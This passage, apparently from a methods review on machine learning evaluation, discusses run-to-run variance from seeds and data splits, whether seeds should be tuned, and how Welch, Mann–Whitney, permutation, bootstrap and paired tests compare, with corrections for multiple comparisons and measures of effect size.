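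We cannot estimate ρ from the scores of one experiment. Suppose V is 1, so single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If ρ is 0.5, half the variance comes from the shared choices, and the 100 scores scatter around their own mean with a standard deviation of only 0.71 points. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 0.07 points, but the true standard error of the mean is about 0.71 points, ten times as large.

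This is why varying more sources improves the estimate, even though it makes individual scores more scattered. For example, suppose initial weights contribute a variance of 1, the data split contributes a variance of 4, and the two add up. Ten runs on one fixed split give a mean with a variance of 4 + 1/10 = 4.1. If each run also gets a new split, the variance of the mean is 5/10 = 0.5. The typical error falls from 2.0 points to 0.7 with the same number of training runs.

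Bouthillier and colleagues tested this by repeating the estimator that uses a single hyperparameter search 20 times, each time with different fixed choices. When they varied only the initial weights, 100 runs never gave a better estimate than about two ideal runs. When they varied only the data split, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and ten ideal runs, depending on the task. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, the equivalent was between two and 100. They base their advice to randomise as many sources of variation as possible on this last result, but its lower end shows that on some tasks a single hyperparameter search still spoils the estimate.

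The formula describes the mean of one method, and a comparison of two methods can be more accurate than the formula implies. If a test set is easy for both methods, its effect partly cancels when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend giving both methods the same split in each pair of runs. Luck in the hyperparameter search does not cancel this way, because each method has its own search.

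Even the ideal estimator draws all its splits from one finite data set. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, want to estimate performance on the wider population from which that data set came. Their variance formula has the same form, but the correlation now arises because the splits share examples. A common approximation sets this correlation equal to the share of the data used for testing. If that were exact, then with 20% of the data in each test set, any number of splits would be at most as informative as five independent ones. In practice, they found that adding splits kept helping for longer than the approximation implies. On real data, 20 splits reduced the test-set noise as much as making a single test set up to about 11 times larger. This figure excludes real differences in quality between the trained models.

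Researchers can use the full design when models train quickly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, drew a new data split and 30 new hyperparameter settings for each of 30 repetitions, with eight architectures on five benchmarks. This required training 36,000 models and took about 8,000 GPU-hours, or 13 minutes per model. The same design would be impractical for a model that takes a week to train.

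### Bethard's objection

Bethard agrees that researchers should compare distributions rather than single scores, but he objects to producing those distributions by varying only the seed. To find out how researchers use seeds, he searched an archive of computational linguistics papers in June 2021 for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". He discarded irrelevant results and sorted the remaining 85 papers by their main use of seeds.

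| Use of the seed | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the seed that does best on validation data | Safe | 12 |
| Combining models from several seeds into one predictor | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring how sensitive a method is to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Using one fixed seed throughout | Risky | 24 |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

By this count, 48 of the 85 papers used seeds in a risky way. The count is rough, because one person sorted the papers and the sample was just the results the search page displayed. Bethard suspects it understates the use of a single fixed seed, because papers that never mention their seed did not appear in the search. Half of the 48 count as risky only if his objection to seed-only comparisons is right.

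The objection to varying only the seed starts from the purpose of the comparison. To compare the *best* model that each architecture can produce, a researcher should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. Most seeds produce worse models than the best one, so most of a distribution over seeds is irrelevant to this comparison. To compare whole *families* of models, a researcher should vary all the hyperparameters, because a family includes every setting. Varying only the seed then gives what Bethard calls "a small biased slice of the family".

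Bouthillier and colleagues support the second half of this argument: they found that 100 runs with new initial weights can be worth fewer than two ideal ones. Bethard's example of a risky comparison is Reimers and Gurevych's rerun of the two name taggers, but their paper also contains the kind of comparison he recommends. To compare two designs for the last layer of a tagger, they drew hundreds of random configurations and trained each with both designs. In English named-entity recognition, the conditional random field, which takes neighbouring labels into account, beat the simpler softmax layer in 210 of 232 configurations, by a median of 0.66 points. In event detection, softmax won in 62% of the configurations. Rerunning one configuration with new seeds could not have shown how widely either result holds.

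But few people use a method with randomly drawn settings. They tune it first, and a method that fails with most learning rates may still be excellent with the right one. The result of a comparison over random settings also depends on the ranges the researcher draws from. Most readers probably want to know how well a method does after a normal amount of tuning, and neither of Bethard's two purposes quite covers this. The ideal estimator measures it, because every run includes its own search for good settings. Eve and colleagues also treat tuning as part of the learning method.

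The right choice of sources therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| This trained model is better than that one. | The test examples |
| With these settings, A tends to beat B on this benchmark. | Initial weights, data order, dropout and augmentation |
| After tuning, A tends to beat B on data of this kind. | All of these, the data split and the hyperparameter search |
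| A tends to beat B over a range of settings. | All of these, with hyperparameters drawn at random from a stated range |

Score distributions over seeds are enough to support the claim about fixed settings on one benchmark, but not the broader claims below it.

### Should researchers tune the seed?

Bethard's advice to tune the seed assumes that a seed with a good validation score will also do well on new data. Trying many seeds does find higher scores. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard remarks that the 1.82-point gap between the best and worst seeds would be taken for a real advance in computer vision. On the larger ImageNet dataset, 50 seeds gave a gap of about 0.4 points for each of three pretrained networks.

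So many draws should produce a wide range of scores. Among 10,000 draws from a bell curve, the highest typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, which here would be 90.9%. Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but the scan cannot establish this, because every network was tested on the same images and the highest-scoring one may just have suited them.

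Seeds that Jordan chose for their high scores on one half of the CIFAR-10 test set had almost no advantage on the other half. Even the best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

The fully trained networks made their errors almost independently. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Jordan calculated that if every image were an independent coin toss with its own odds, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149, so almost none of the variation came from real differences in quality between the networks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates the same point with two models that both score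 60% but agree on only 20% of their predictions.

A seed also differs from an ordinary hyperparameter in how well it can be reused. A good learning rate usually remains a reasonable choice after a small change to the data or the code, but a lucky seed probably does not, since changing one weight by a tenth of a percent alters the trained network almost as much as changing the seed. The researcher can still keep the trained model. In differentially private learning, which adds random noise to training to protect people's data, tuning the seed is not permissible. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) states that the seed "must truly be selected at random".

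### When a lucky run is a better model

Jordan's result seems to conflict with findings on language tasks. Reimers and Gurevych found a significant difference (p < 0.0001) between the best and worst of the 86 runs of the Ma and Hovy tagger, even after correcting for the number of seeds, so the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain it.

Both results can be right, because the share of the variance that carries over to new data depends on the training. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller version, BERT-base, picking the top 15% of runs by validation score raised the test score by 0.09 points. For BERT-large, whose fine-tuning is unstable, accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs, and most of the variation carried over to new data.

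The taggers' results allow a similar estimate. On the English names, Reimers and Gurevych's bootstrap test implies that noise from the choice of test sentences would by itself produce a gap of more than about 0.42 points in 5% of pairs. The actual gaps exceeded 0.83 points in 5% of pairs. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, noise accounts for (0.42/0.83)², or 26%, of the variance, and real differences for the other 74%. With that split, 32% of the pairs should differ significantly, which is close to the measured 31%.

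| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on new data | Share of variance that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.03 | 8% |
| BERT-base, paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |
| Tagger, TempEval 3 events | 0.53 | 0.32 | 35% |
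| Tagger, English names | 0.30 | 0.26 | 74% |
| Tagger, ACE 2005 events | 1.56 | 1.39 | 79% |

The standard deviations are in percentage points. The first five rows use Jordan's estimates, and the last three use the calculation above.

Some seeds, then, do produce taggers that are better on the test text, but researchers can't necessarily find them. If the development sentences were of the same kind as the test sentences and equally numerous, the correlation between development and test scores on the English names should be about 0.74. Reimers and Gurevych measured a rank correlation of 0.234. With a correlation that low, choosing the best of 50 runs by development score would raise the test score by only about 0.16 points on average, while a perfect choice would raise it by nearly 0.6. Most of what makes a tagger better on the test text seems not to help it on the development text.

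Jordan's experiments with shifted test data support the same conclusion. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on images like the training images. It rose to 0.18 on artistic renditions and on objects in unusual positions, and to 0.26 on sketches. But the runs that did well on one shifted set were mostly no better on another. The only appreciable correlation was between the sketches and the renditions, many of which look like sketches, and even there one score explained 14% of the variance in the other. The networks did differ in quality, but each was better only at particular kinds of image.

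Whether a seed that scores well on one test set also scores well on another also depends on the measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) counted the test images for which a program could prove that small changes to the image would not alter a network's answer. On handwritten digits, the correlation across seeds between the counts on two test sets was at least 0.966, so seeds that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

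### Recent measurements on shifted data and pretrained models

Shifted data bring out real differences between runs, so comparisons between methods on such data can reverse from one run to the next. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested two rules for choosing hyperparameters when the final test data come from a different source than the training data. In the tasks where a rule picked a different configuration than ordinary validation did, the researchers retrained both configurations with five seeds. The better configuration depended on the seed in 10 of 12 tasks for one rule and in 11 of 14 for the other.

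The choice of seed can also affect results for large models, on some measures more than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three-billion-parameter language models with and without a preliminary phase on artificial data, using three seeds that changed both the initial weights and the data order. The preliminary phase produced large gains on two text-completion benchmarks with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

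The clearest evidence on pretraining comes from a small artificial setting. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. They then taught each model to calculate the angle between two lines that connect cities, a new task. The cities in each training example were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

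Half of the models reached an accuracy of at least 0.89 on new examples of the kind they had trained on. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which models would do well on the mixed examples, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. The initial weights alone did not make a model good either. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

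Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed affected scores much less than the pretraining seed did, except in models of middling quality. Many researchers download one pretrained model, fine-tune it with several seeds and report the spread. In Yang and Park's experiment, that procedure would usually have produced a narrow range of scores, and starting from another pretrained model could have produced an equally narrow range around a different score.

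## Which significance test suits two sets of scores?

Once researchers have decided what to vary, they train each method several times and get two sets of scores. Take five runs each of two new methods:

| Method | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2, 90.6, 90.8, 91.0, 91.4 | 90.80 | 0.45 |
| B | 89.9, 90.1, 90.4, 90.5, 90.7 | 90.32 | 0.32 |

A leads by 0.48 points, but the two sets overlap. Researchers commonly use one of five tests to judge whether chance could explain such a lead. The tests have different null hypotheses, so they can give different results for the same ten scores.

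| Test | Null hypothesis | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Both methods have the same mean score. | 0.09 |
| Mann–Whitney U | A run of A is as likely to beat a run of B as to lose to it. | 0.095 |
| Permutation test | Both methods have the same score distribution. | 0.103 |
| Bootstrap test | Both methods have the same mean score. | 0.03 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Differences between paired runs are symmetric around zero. | Depends on the pairing |

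### Welch's t-test

Welch's test divides the lead by its standard error, which it calculates from the two variances (the squared standard deviations) and the numbers of runs:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

For the ten scores, this is 0.48/√(0.200/5 + 0.102/5) = 0.48/0.246, or about 1.95.

With only five runs per method, the standard deviations are themselves rough estimates, so large values of t occur by chance more often than a bell curve would suggest. The test allows for this through the *degrees of freedom*, a number that is smaller when the standard error is less certain:

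ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)]

Here ν is 0.0604²/(0.0400²/4 + 0.0204²/4), or about 7.2. With 7.2 degrees of freedom, the absolute value of t must exceed about 2.35 for p to fall below 0.05. A t of 1.95 gives p = 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.10 to 1.06 points.

Student's t-test assumes that both methods have the same variance. Colas and colleagues argued in 2018 that this rarely holds for two different algorithms. Welch's version works almost as well when the variances are equal. For example, Student's test gives 0.087 for the same scores.

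Welch's test assumes that the runs are independent and that the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The second assumption matters less as the number of runs grows, because averages of many runs are close to bell-shaped even when single scores are not. With few runs, one failed run can make the test unreliable. If B's worst run had scored 69.9, A's lead would have grown from 0.48 to 4.48 points, but B's standard deviation would have grown by a larger factor, and the p-value would have risen from 0.09 to 0.34.

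### Mann–Whitney U

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares every run of A with every run of B and counts A's wins, the pairs in which A scores higher. A's lowest score, 90.2, is higher than two of B's scores. The next, 90.6, is higher than four, and the other three are higher than all five, so U = 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 wins in 25 pairs. A tie would count as half a win. Some software reports the number of losses instead, which is 4 here.

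If the two methods had identical score distributions, all 252 ways of choosing A's five scores from the ten would be equally likely. A gets at least 21 wins in 12 of them and at most 4 in another 12, so the exact p-value is 24/252, or 0.095. For a p-value below 0.05, A would need at least 23 wins.

The collapsed run would not change this result, because 89.9 was already B's lowest score. The test is therefore useful when some runs fail badly and the researcher doesn't need to account for how badly they fail.

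Many texts describe the test as a comparison of medians, including Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) and *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*. *Randomized approaches for identifiability analysis and model reduction in fibrin polymerization kinetics* does too, but then correctly gives the null hypothesis as P(X<Y) = 1/2.

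The two descriptions can favour different methods. Suppose one method scores 88, 90 or 91, each with probability one third, and another scores 88.5, 89.5 or 93, also with equal probability. The first has the higher median, 90 against 89.5, but wins only four of the nine possible pairings. With enough runs, the Mann–Whitney test would therefore favour the second. According to *Statistics decrypted*, the test compares medians only if both distributions have the same shape.

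Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, drew samples from two skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians, but standard deviations that differed by 10%. With 1,000 observations per group, Welch's test gave a significant result in 5.1% of trials and the Mann–Whitney test in 99%. The Mann–Whitney results were correct, because that test checks whether a draw from one distribution is as likely to be lower as higher than a draw from the other, and here the chance of it being lower was 56%.

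Few machine learning studies have 1,000 runs. With ten observations per group, the average rate over 32 combinations of skew and spread was 9.5% for the Mann–Whitney test and 4.0% for Welch's test. The Mann–Whitney test is still useful for comparing learning methods, since it often makes sense to ask which method would win if each ran once more, but it is a mistake to report the answer as a difference in medians.

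### The permutation test

A permutation test reassigns the labels A and B to the scores in every possible way and recalculates the lead each time. Of the 252 ways to label the ten scores, 26, including the actual labelling, give a lead of at least 0.48 points in either direction, so the p-value is 26/252, or 0.103.

The permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and if the two methods have the same distribution, its false positive rate never exceeds the chosen level. But researchers usually want to know whether the means differ, and two methods can have equal means but different spreads. Chung and Romano (2013) show in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that the false positive rate can then exceed the chosen level, even in very large samples.

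Their formulas explain why. The true variance of the lead is

σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

but when the means are equal, shuffling the labels in a large sample reproduces a variance of

σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A

with the numbers of runs swapped. If both methods have the same number of runs, the two expressions are equal and the test works. Suppose instead that a researcher has 100 runs of a steady baseline with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and 25 runs of an erratic new method with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true variance is 0.0148, but shuffling gives 0.0052. The test would find a difference between the means in about 25% of such comparisons when none exists. If the researcher had run the erratic method 100 times and the baseline 25 times, the test would almost never find anything.

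The remedy is to recalculate Welch's t for each relabelling instead of the lead in mean score. This *studentised* test remains exact when the distributions are identical, and becomes approximately correct for equal means as the number of runs grows. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that it is just as easy to implement as the unstudentised test. When both methods have the same number of runs, the two tests give the same p-value, because a larger lead then always means a larger t. Chung and Romano found that a permutation test on the difference in medians generally fails unless the two distributions are the same, however many runs each method has.

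With 20 runs per method there are about 138 billion relabellings, so software draws a random selection. If b of w random relabellings give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value should be (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this p-value is exact when the draws are all different and exclude the original labelling. Many programs report b/w instead, which is sometimes exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this makes p-values too small by about 1/w.

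### The bootstrap test

The bootstrap test uses the observed scores as a stand-in for the whole distribution. It resamples five scores with replacement from A's five and five from B's five, calculates the difference between the means, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher declares a difference.

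For the ten scores, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91 points, so the bootstrap test finds a significant difference where the other tests do not, but only because the interval is too narrow. Resampling five scores underestimates the standard error by a factor of √(4/5), because it divides the sum of squared deviations by 5, while the usual variance estimate divides by 4. The bootstrap also does not account for uncertainty in the standard deviations, which Welch's test handles through the degrees of freedom. Together, these two effects make the bootstrap interval about three quarters as wide as Welch's.

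Many people turn to the bootstrap because they have few observations. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls this backward. In 2018, Colas and colleagues found that Welch's test and the bootstrap disagreed on real scores from two variants of the DDPG algorithm. With five runs of each variant, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero. With ten runs each, both tests found a difference, so the bootstrap had been right in this case. However, it had a high false positive rate when they compared an algorithm with itself.

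In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) recommend almost stochastic order, a test that compares whole distributions, when the score distributions are unusual or unknown. They say that researchers who want p-values can use a bootstrap or permutation test, and that the bootstrap has higher power. Simulations by Colas and colleagues (2019) suggest that this advantage comes mostly from the bootstrap's higher rate of false positives when there are few runs. With five runs per method and a true difference of one standard deviation, the bootstrap detected the difference 46% of the time and Welch's test 27%. With 20 runs, where the bootstrap gives fewer false positives, the figures were 89% and 86%.

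### When does pairing by seed help?

The tests so far treat all ten runs as independent. If each run of A is naturally paired with a run of B, a researcher can instead analyse the five differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. It then compares this sum with the sums from all possible combinations of signs. A sign-flip test does the same with the differences themselves instead of their ranks. A paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error.

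Whether pairing helps depends on this formula:

variance of a difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between paired scores. If runs with the same seed or data split tend to score high or low together, ρ is positive and the differences vary less than they would if the scores were uncorrelated. The table shows two ways seeds 1 to 5 might have produced the ten scores, with A's scores in the order 90.2, 90.6, 90.8, 91.0, 91.4 both times.

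| | Scores move together | Scores are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| B's scores with the same seeds | 89.9, 90.1, 90.4, 90.5, 90.7 | 90.5, 90.4, 90.1, 89.9, 90.7 |
| A − B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 1.1, 0.7 |
| Correlation | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Paired t-test | t = 7.2, p = 0.002 | t = 2.0, p = 0.12 |
| Signed-rank test | p = 0.06 | p = 0.19 |

Both columns have the same scores and the same lead for A, but the evidence for A is far stronger in the first. The pairing has to come from the experiment, because sorting both lists and then pairing them off will always produce something like the first column.

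When the two sets of scores are unrelated, pairing them reduces the test's power. A paired t-test with five pairs has only 4 degrees of freedom, compared with up to 8 for the unpaired test, so t must exceed 2.78 instead of about 2.31. If both methods have similar spreads, pairing increases power only if the correlation is above roughly 0.3.

A shared data split can easily make two methods' scores correlate, because a hard test set lowers both. A shared seed probably won't, since a seed that helps one method can hurt the other. Colas and colleagues treat the scores of different reinforcement learning algorithms as unpaired.

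Pairing makes more sense when the two runs share more than a number. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why language models sometimes improve when reinforcement learning rewards their answers at random. In one experiment, they trained two versions of a model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and started the trainable weights they added to each version at the same values. They did this 16 times, and the two runs in each pair shared nearly everything except the version of the model.

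Mao and colleagues also state that their sign-flip tests assume the differences are independent and symmetric around zero if neither side is better, and that equal means alone are not enough. The signed-rank test requires the same symmetry. If the differences are skewed, it can give a significant result even when their median is zero.

### The floor under small samples

Tests that count arrangements have a smallest possible p-value, which depends on the number of arrangements. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to assign the method labels to the scores. If all three runs of A beat all three runs of B, only that arrangement and its mirror image are as extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. When runs are paired, the difference within each pair can have either sign, so the smallest two-sided p-value for n pairs is 2/2ⁿ.

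| Runs per method | Lowest p, permutation or Mann–Whitney | Lowest p, signed-rank or sign-flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

A paired comparison therefore needs at least six pairs for the signed-rank test to give a p-value below 0.05. This is why the p-value in the first column of the pairing example was 0.06 even though A won with all five seeds.

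For larger samples, software often replaces the exact Mann–Whitney calculation with a bell-curve approximation. With few runs, this approximation can give a p-value below the smallest one the exact test can produce. For complete separation with three runs against three, it gives 0.0495 without the usual small-sample correction, while the exact value is 0.10. Researchers with few runs should check that their software uses the exact method.

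The smallest possible p-value does not depend on how large the difference is. At one stage of a model's training, Mao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers gave an accuracy 90 points higher on average than random rewards did. They had only four pairs, so the p-value was 0.125, the smallest possible.

A t-test has no such minimum p-value, because it uses the size of the gap. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, three runs of the new method beat three of the baseline by at least 7.1 standard deviations. A permutation test would give a p-value of 0.10. Welch's test would give a t of about 8.7 and, if the two spreads are similar, a p-value of about 0.001. The smaller p-value depends on the scores being normally distributed, which can't be checked with three runs. But with a gap this large, the distribution would have to be very strange for the conclusion to be wrong.

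### False positives on simulated and real scores

Colas and colleagues evaluated these tests in 2019 by drawing sets of scores from known distributions. They first shifted the distributions to have the same median for the rank tests and the same mean for the others, so any significant difference was a false positive. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times at a significance level of 0.05.

When both methods' scores had the same bell-shaped distribution, the bootstrap test gave far too many false positives unless each method had more than 40 runs. Most of the other problems appeared when the two distributions differed. The table compares Welch's test with the Mann–Whitney test. A bimodal distribution has two humps, as when runs either succeed or get stuck, and a log-normal distribution has a long tail of high scores.

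| Distributions | Welch's test | Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Two bimodal, one twice as wide | Slightly above 5% with fewer than 10 runs | Above 10% with any number of runs |
| Two log-normal, one twice as wide | About 7%, even with 50 runs | At most 5% with more than 10 runs |
| Normal and log-normal, equally wide | Up to about 10% | Very high, and rising with more runs |
| Normal, and log-normal twice as wide | About 10%, even with many runs | Very high |

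Colas and colleagues conclude that the Mann–Whitney test is unreliable unless the two distributions have the same shape, but the third row supports a milder conclusion. Although they had equalised the medians, a score drawn from a log-normal distribution is higher than one drawn from a bell curve with the same median more than half the time, because the log-normal's high scores lie further from the median than its low ones. The test was correctly detecting this difference, which is why it did so more often as the number of runs grew.

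The first row shows a real fault in the test. The rate stayed above 10% but did not grow, which suggests that each side won about half of the pairings. The test still went wrong because it calculates its p-value as if the two distributions were identical, when one was twice as wide as the other. Fagerland mentions the Brunner–Munzel test, a version that adjusts for unequal variances, but found that it performs similarly.

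Welch's test also has trouble with skewed scores, but it did much better in Fagerland's simulations, where its false positive rate was close to 5% with 25 or more observations per group. Both groups in those simulations were equally skewed, so the effects of the skew partly cancelled in the difference between the means. They cannot cancel when only one method's scores have a long tail. Ulmer and colleagues similarly found false positive rates of around 5% for the usual tests on four kinds of distribution, but they always drew both sets of scores from the same distribution.

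To get real scores, Colas and colleagues ran two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on the simulated running robot. TD3's standard deviation was 15% larger than SAC's. After they equalised the centres of the two sets of scores, the only increase in false positives they noted was a small one for the ranked t-test, which applies a t-test to ranks. This is reassuring, but it covers only one pair of algorithms on one task.

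Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, when the scores may not be bell-shaped. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per method (their 2018 limit was 20) and against the permutation test with fewer than ten.

The advice on the permutation test seems to rest on a bug in the simulation code. In the simulations, the test detected a difference of half a standard deviation 30% of the time with only two runs per method. An exact test could not have done so, because its lowest possible p-value with two runs per method is 0.33. With ten runs or more, the simulated permutation test detected real differences between bell-shaped distributions about as often as Welch's test. There is no good reason to avoid an exact permutation test with five runs per method.

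### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, each tested at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is below the previous one to match it. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but Holm's method detects at least as many real differences, so Bonferroni has little advantage beyond its simplicity.

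A researcher has to count observations properly before correcting anything. Mao and colleagues treat the training seed as the unit of replication. They tested each model on 200 questions, but all 200 answers from one trained model come from the same run. They first averaged each seed's scores over the stages of a model's development when the same seeds appeared at several stages. One comparison covered three stages with five seeds each, and they counted it as five observations rather than fifteen.

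They then applied Holm's correction twice, once within each of seven groups of related tests and once over all 290 tests together. Their clearest result came from training on random strings of text, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem. With the instruction, accuracy changed by 12.6 points on average, up or down. Without it, the average change was 1.1 points. The change was larger with the instruction for all 32 seeds, which gives the lowest p-value that 32 pairs allow:

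2/2³² = 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰

Multiplying by 290 gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, still far below 0.05. In the next result, changes of more than 10 points occurred in 16 of the 32 runs with the instruction and in none without it. Multiplying its p-value of 0.00003 by 289 gives 0.0088.

With few seeds, correcting for multiple tests can make significance impossible. In one experiment with random rewards, models from a later phase of training scored 17.3 points higher on average than models from an earlier phase. The eight seeds gave a p-value of 0.0078, the lowest possible with eight pairs. But this was one of 12 tests in its group, so the corrected p-value was 12 × 0.0078, or 0.094. No result from eight seeds could have fallen below the 0.05 threshold, and the researchers would have needed at least nine. Anyone planning many comparisons with an exact test should do this calculation before training.

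The corrected p-value also depends on which tests are grouped together. Training on unrelated questions gave scores 10.3 points higher than training on the original maths questions, with a p-value of 0.0023. Correcting for the 18 tests in its group raised this to 0.042, and correcting for all 290 tests would raise it above 0.6. The smaller group seems fairer here, because more than half of the 290 tests only checked whether scores rose or fell within a single condition. But Mao and colleagues chose most of these analyses after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that a correction can't account for earlier choices of what to test.

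### Choosing a test

Welch's t-test is the best default for most comparisons of two learning methods. It compares means, which most papers report, allows for unequal variances, and gives a confidence interval for the difference. The main reasons to choose another test are that some runs collapse, that the distributions are very unequal or oddly shaped, or that each score from one method is truly paired with a score from the other.

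Researchers should choose the test before they see the scores. In the ten-score example, only the bootstrap gives a p-value below 0.05, so someone who tries every test and reports the most favourable one would claim an improvement.

Some tests compare something other than typical scores. *How do my distributions differ?* explains that the null hypothesis of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is that two whole distributions are equal, while that of the F test is that two variances are equal. A significant result from either test does not show which method scores higher.

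| Situation | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The claim is about mean scores | Welch's t-test, at a level of 0.01 if the scores look skewed |
| Some runs collapse, and the claim is about which method usually wins | Mann–Whitney, with the share of wins |
| The distributions have unusual shapes, and each method has at least four runs | Permutation test with Welch's t as the statistic |
| Runs share data splits or other training conditions | Paired t-test, or a signed-rank or sign-flip test with at least six pairs |
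| Each method has 50 runs or more, and the measure has no simple formula for its standard error | Bootstrap |
| Each method has three runs | Welch's t-test if the gap is very large, with all the scores listed |
| The paper makes several comparisons | Any of these, with Holm's correction |

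## How should the size of a difference be measured?

A p-value does not show how much better one method is, because a tiny lead over hundreds of runs can have the same p-value as a large lead over a few. There are at least three ways to express A's lead in the ten scores used to compare the tests, and each omits some information.

| Measure | Value | What it tells a reader | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
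| Difference between the means | 0.48 points (95% interval −0.10 to 1.06) | How much accuracy A gains on average | How often a run of A does worse than a run of B |
| Standardised difference | 1.2 standard deviations | How large the lead is compared with the variation between runs | Whether the lead is large enough to matter |
| P(A>B) | 0.84 | How often a run of A beats a run of B | How much the winner wins by |

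### Points, standard deviations and wins

The difference in points is the easiest measure to use because it is in the units of the score. A lead of 0.48 points means about one more correct answer in every 200. Whether that is a lot depends on the benchmark. Here, B gets 9.68% of the examples wrong, so A's lead removes about a twentieth of B's errors. If B had scored 99%, the same lead would have removed almost half of its errors.

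The standardised difference divides the lead by the typical standard deviation of the two methods, which here is √((0.45² + 0.32²)/2), or 0.39 points. It allows comparisons between benchmarks with different scales, but it can make a trivial gain look impressive. If two methods had standard deviations of 0.02 points, a lead of 0.05 points would be 2.5 standard deviations.

The standardised difference also depends on what the researcher varied between runs. If drawing a new data split for each run doubled the standard deviations, A's standardised lead would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, although its lead in points would be the same. With five runs per method, the estimate of 1.2 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.6.

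The *probability of improvement*, P(A>B), is the chance that a random run of A scores higher than a random run of B. The Mann–Whitney test has already counted the wins: A wins 21 of the 25 possible pairings, or 84%. When both score distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, P(A>B) follows from the standardised difference d:

P(A>B) = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

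| Standardised difference | P(A>B) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 |

The same formula converts the interval for the standardised difference to a P(A>B) between about 0.45 and 0.97, so five runs per method are too few to rule out that B wins slightly more often than A.

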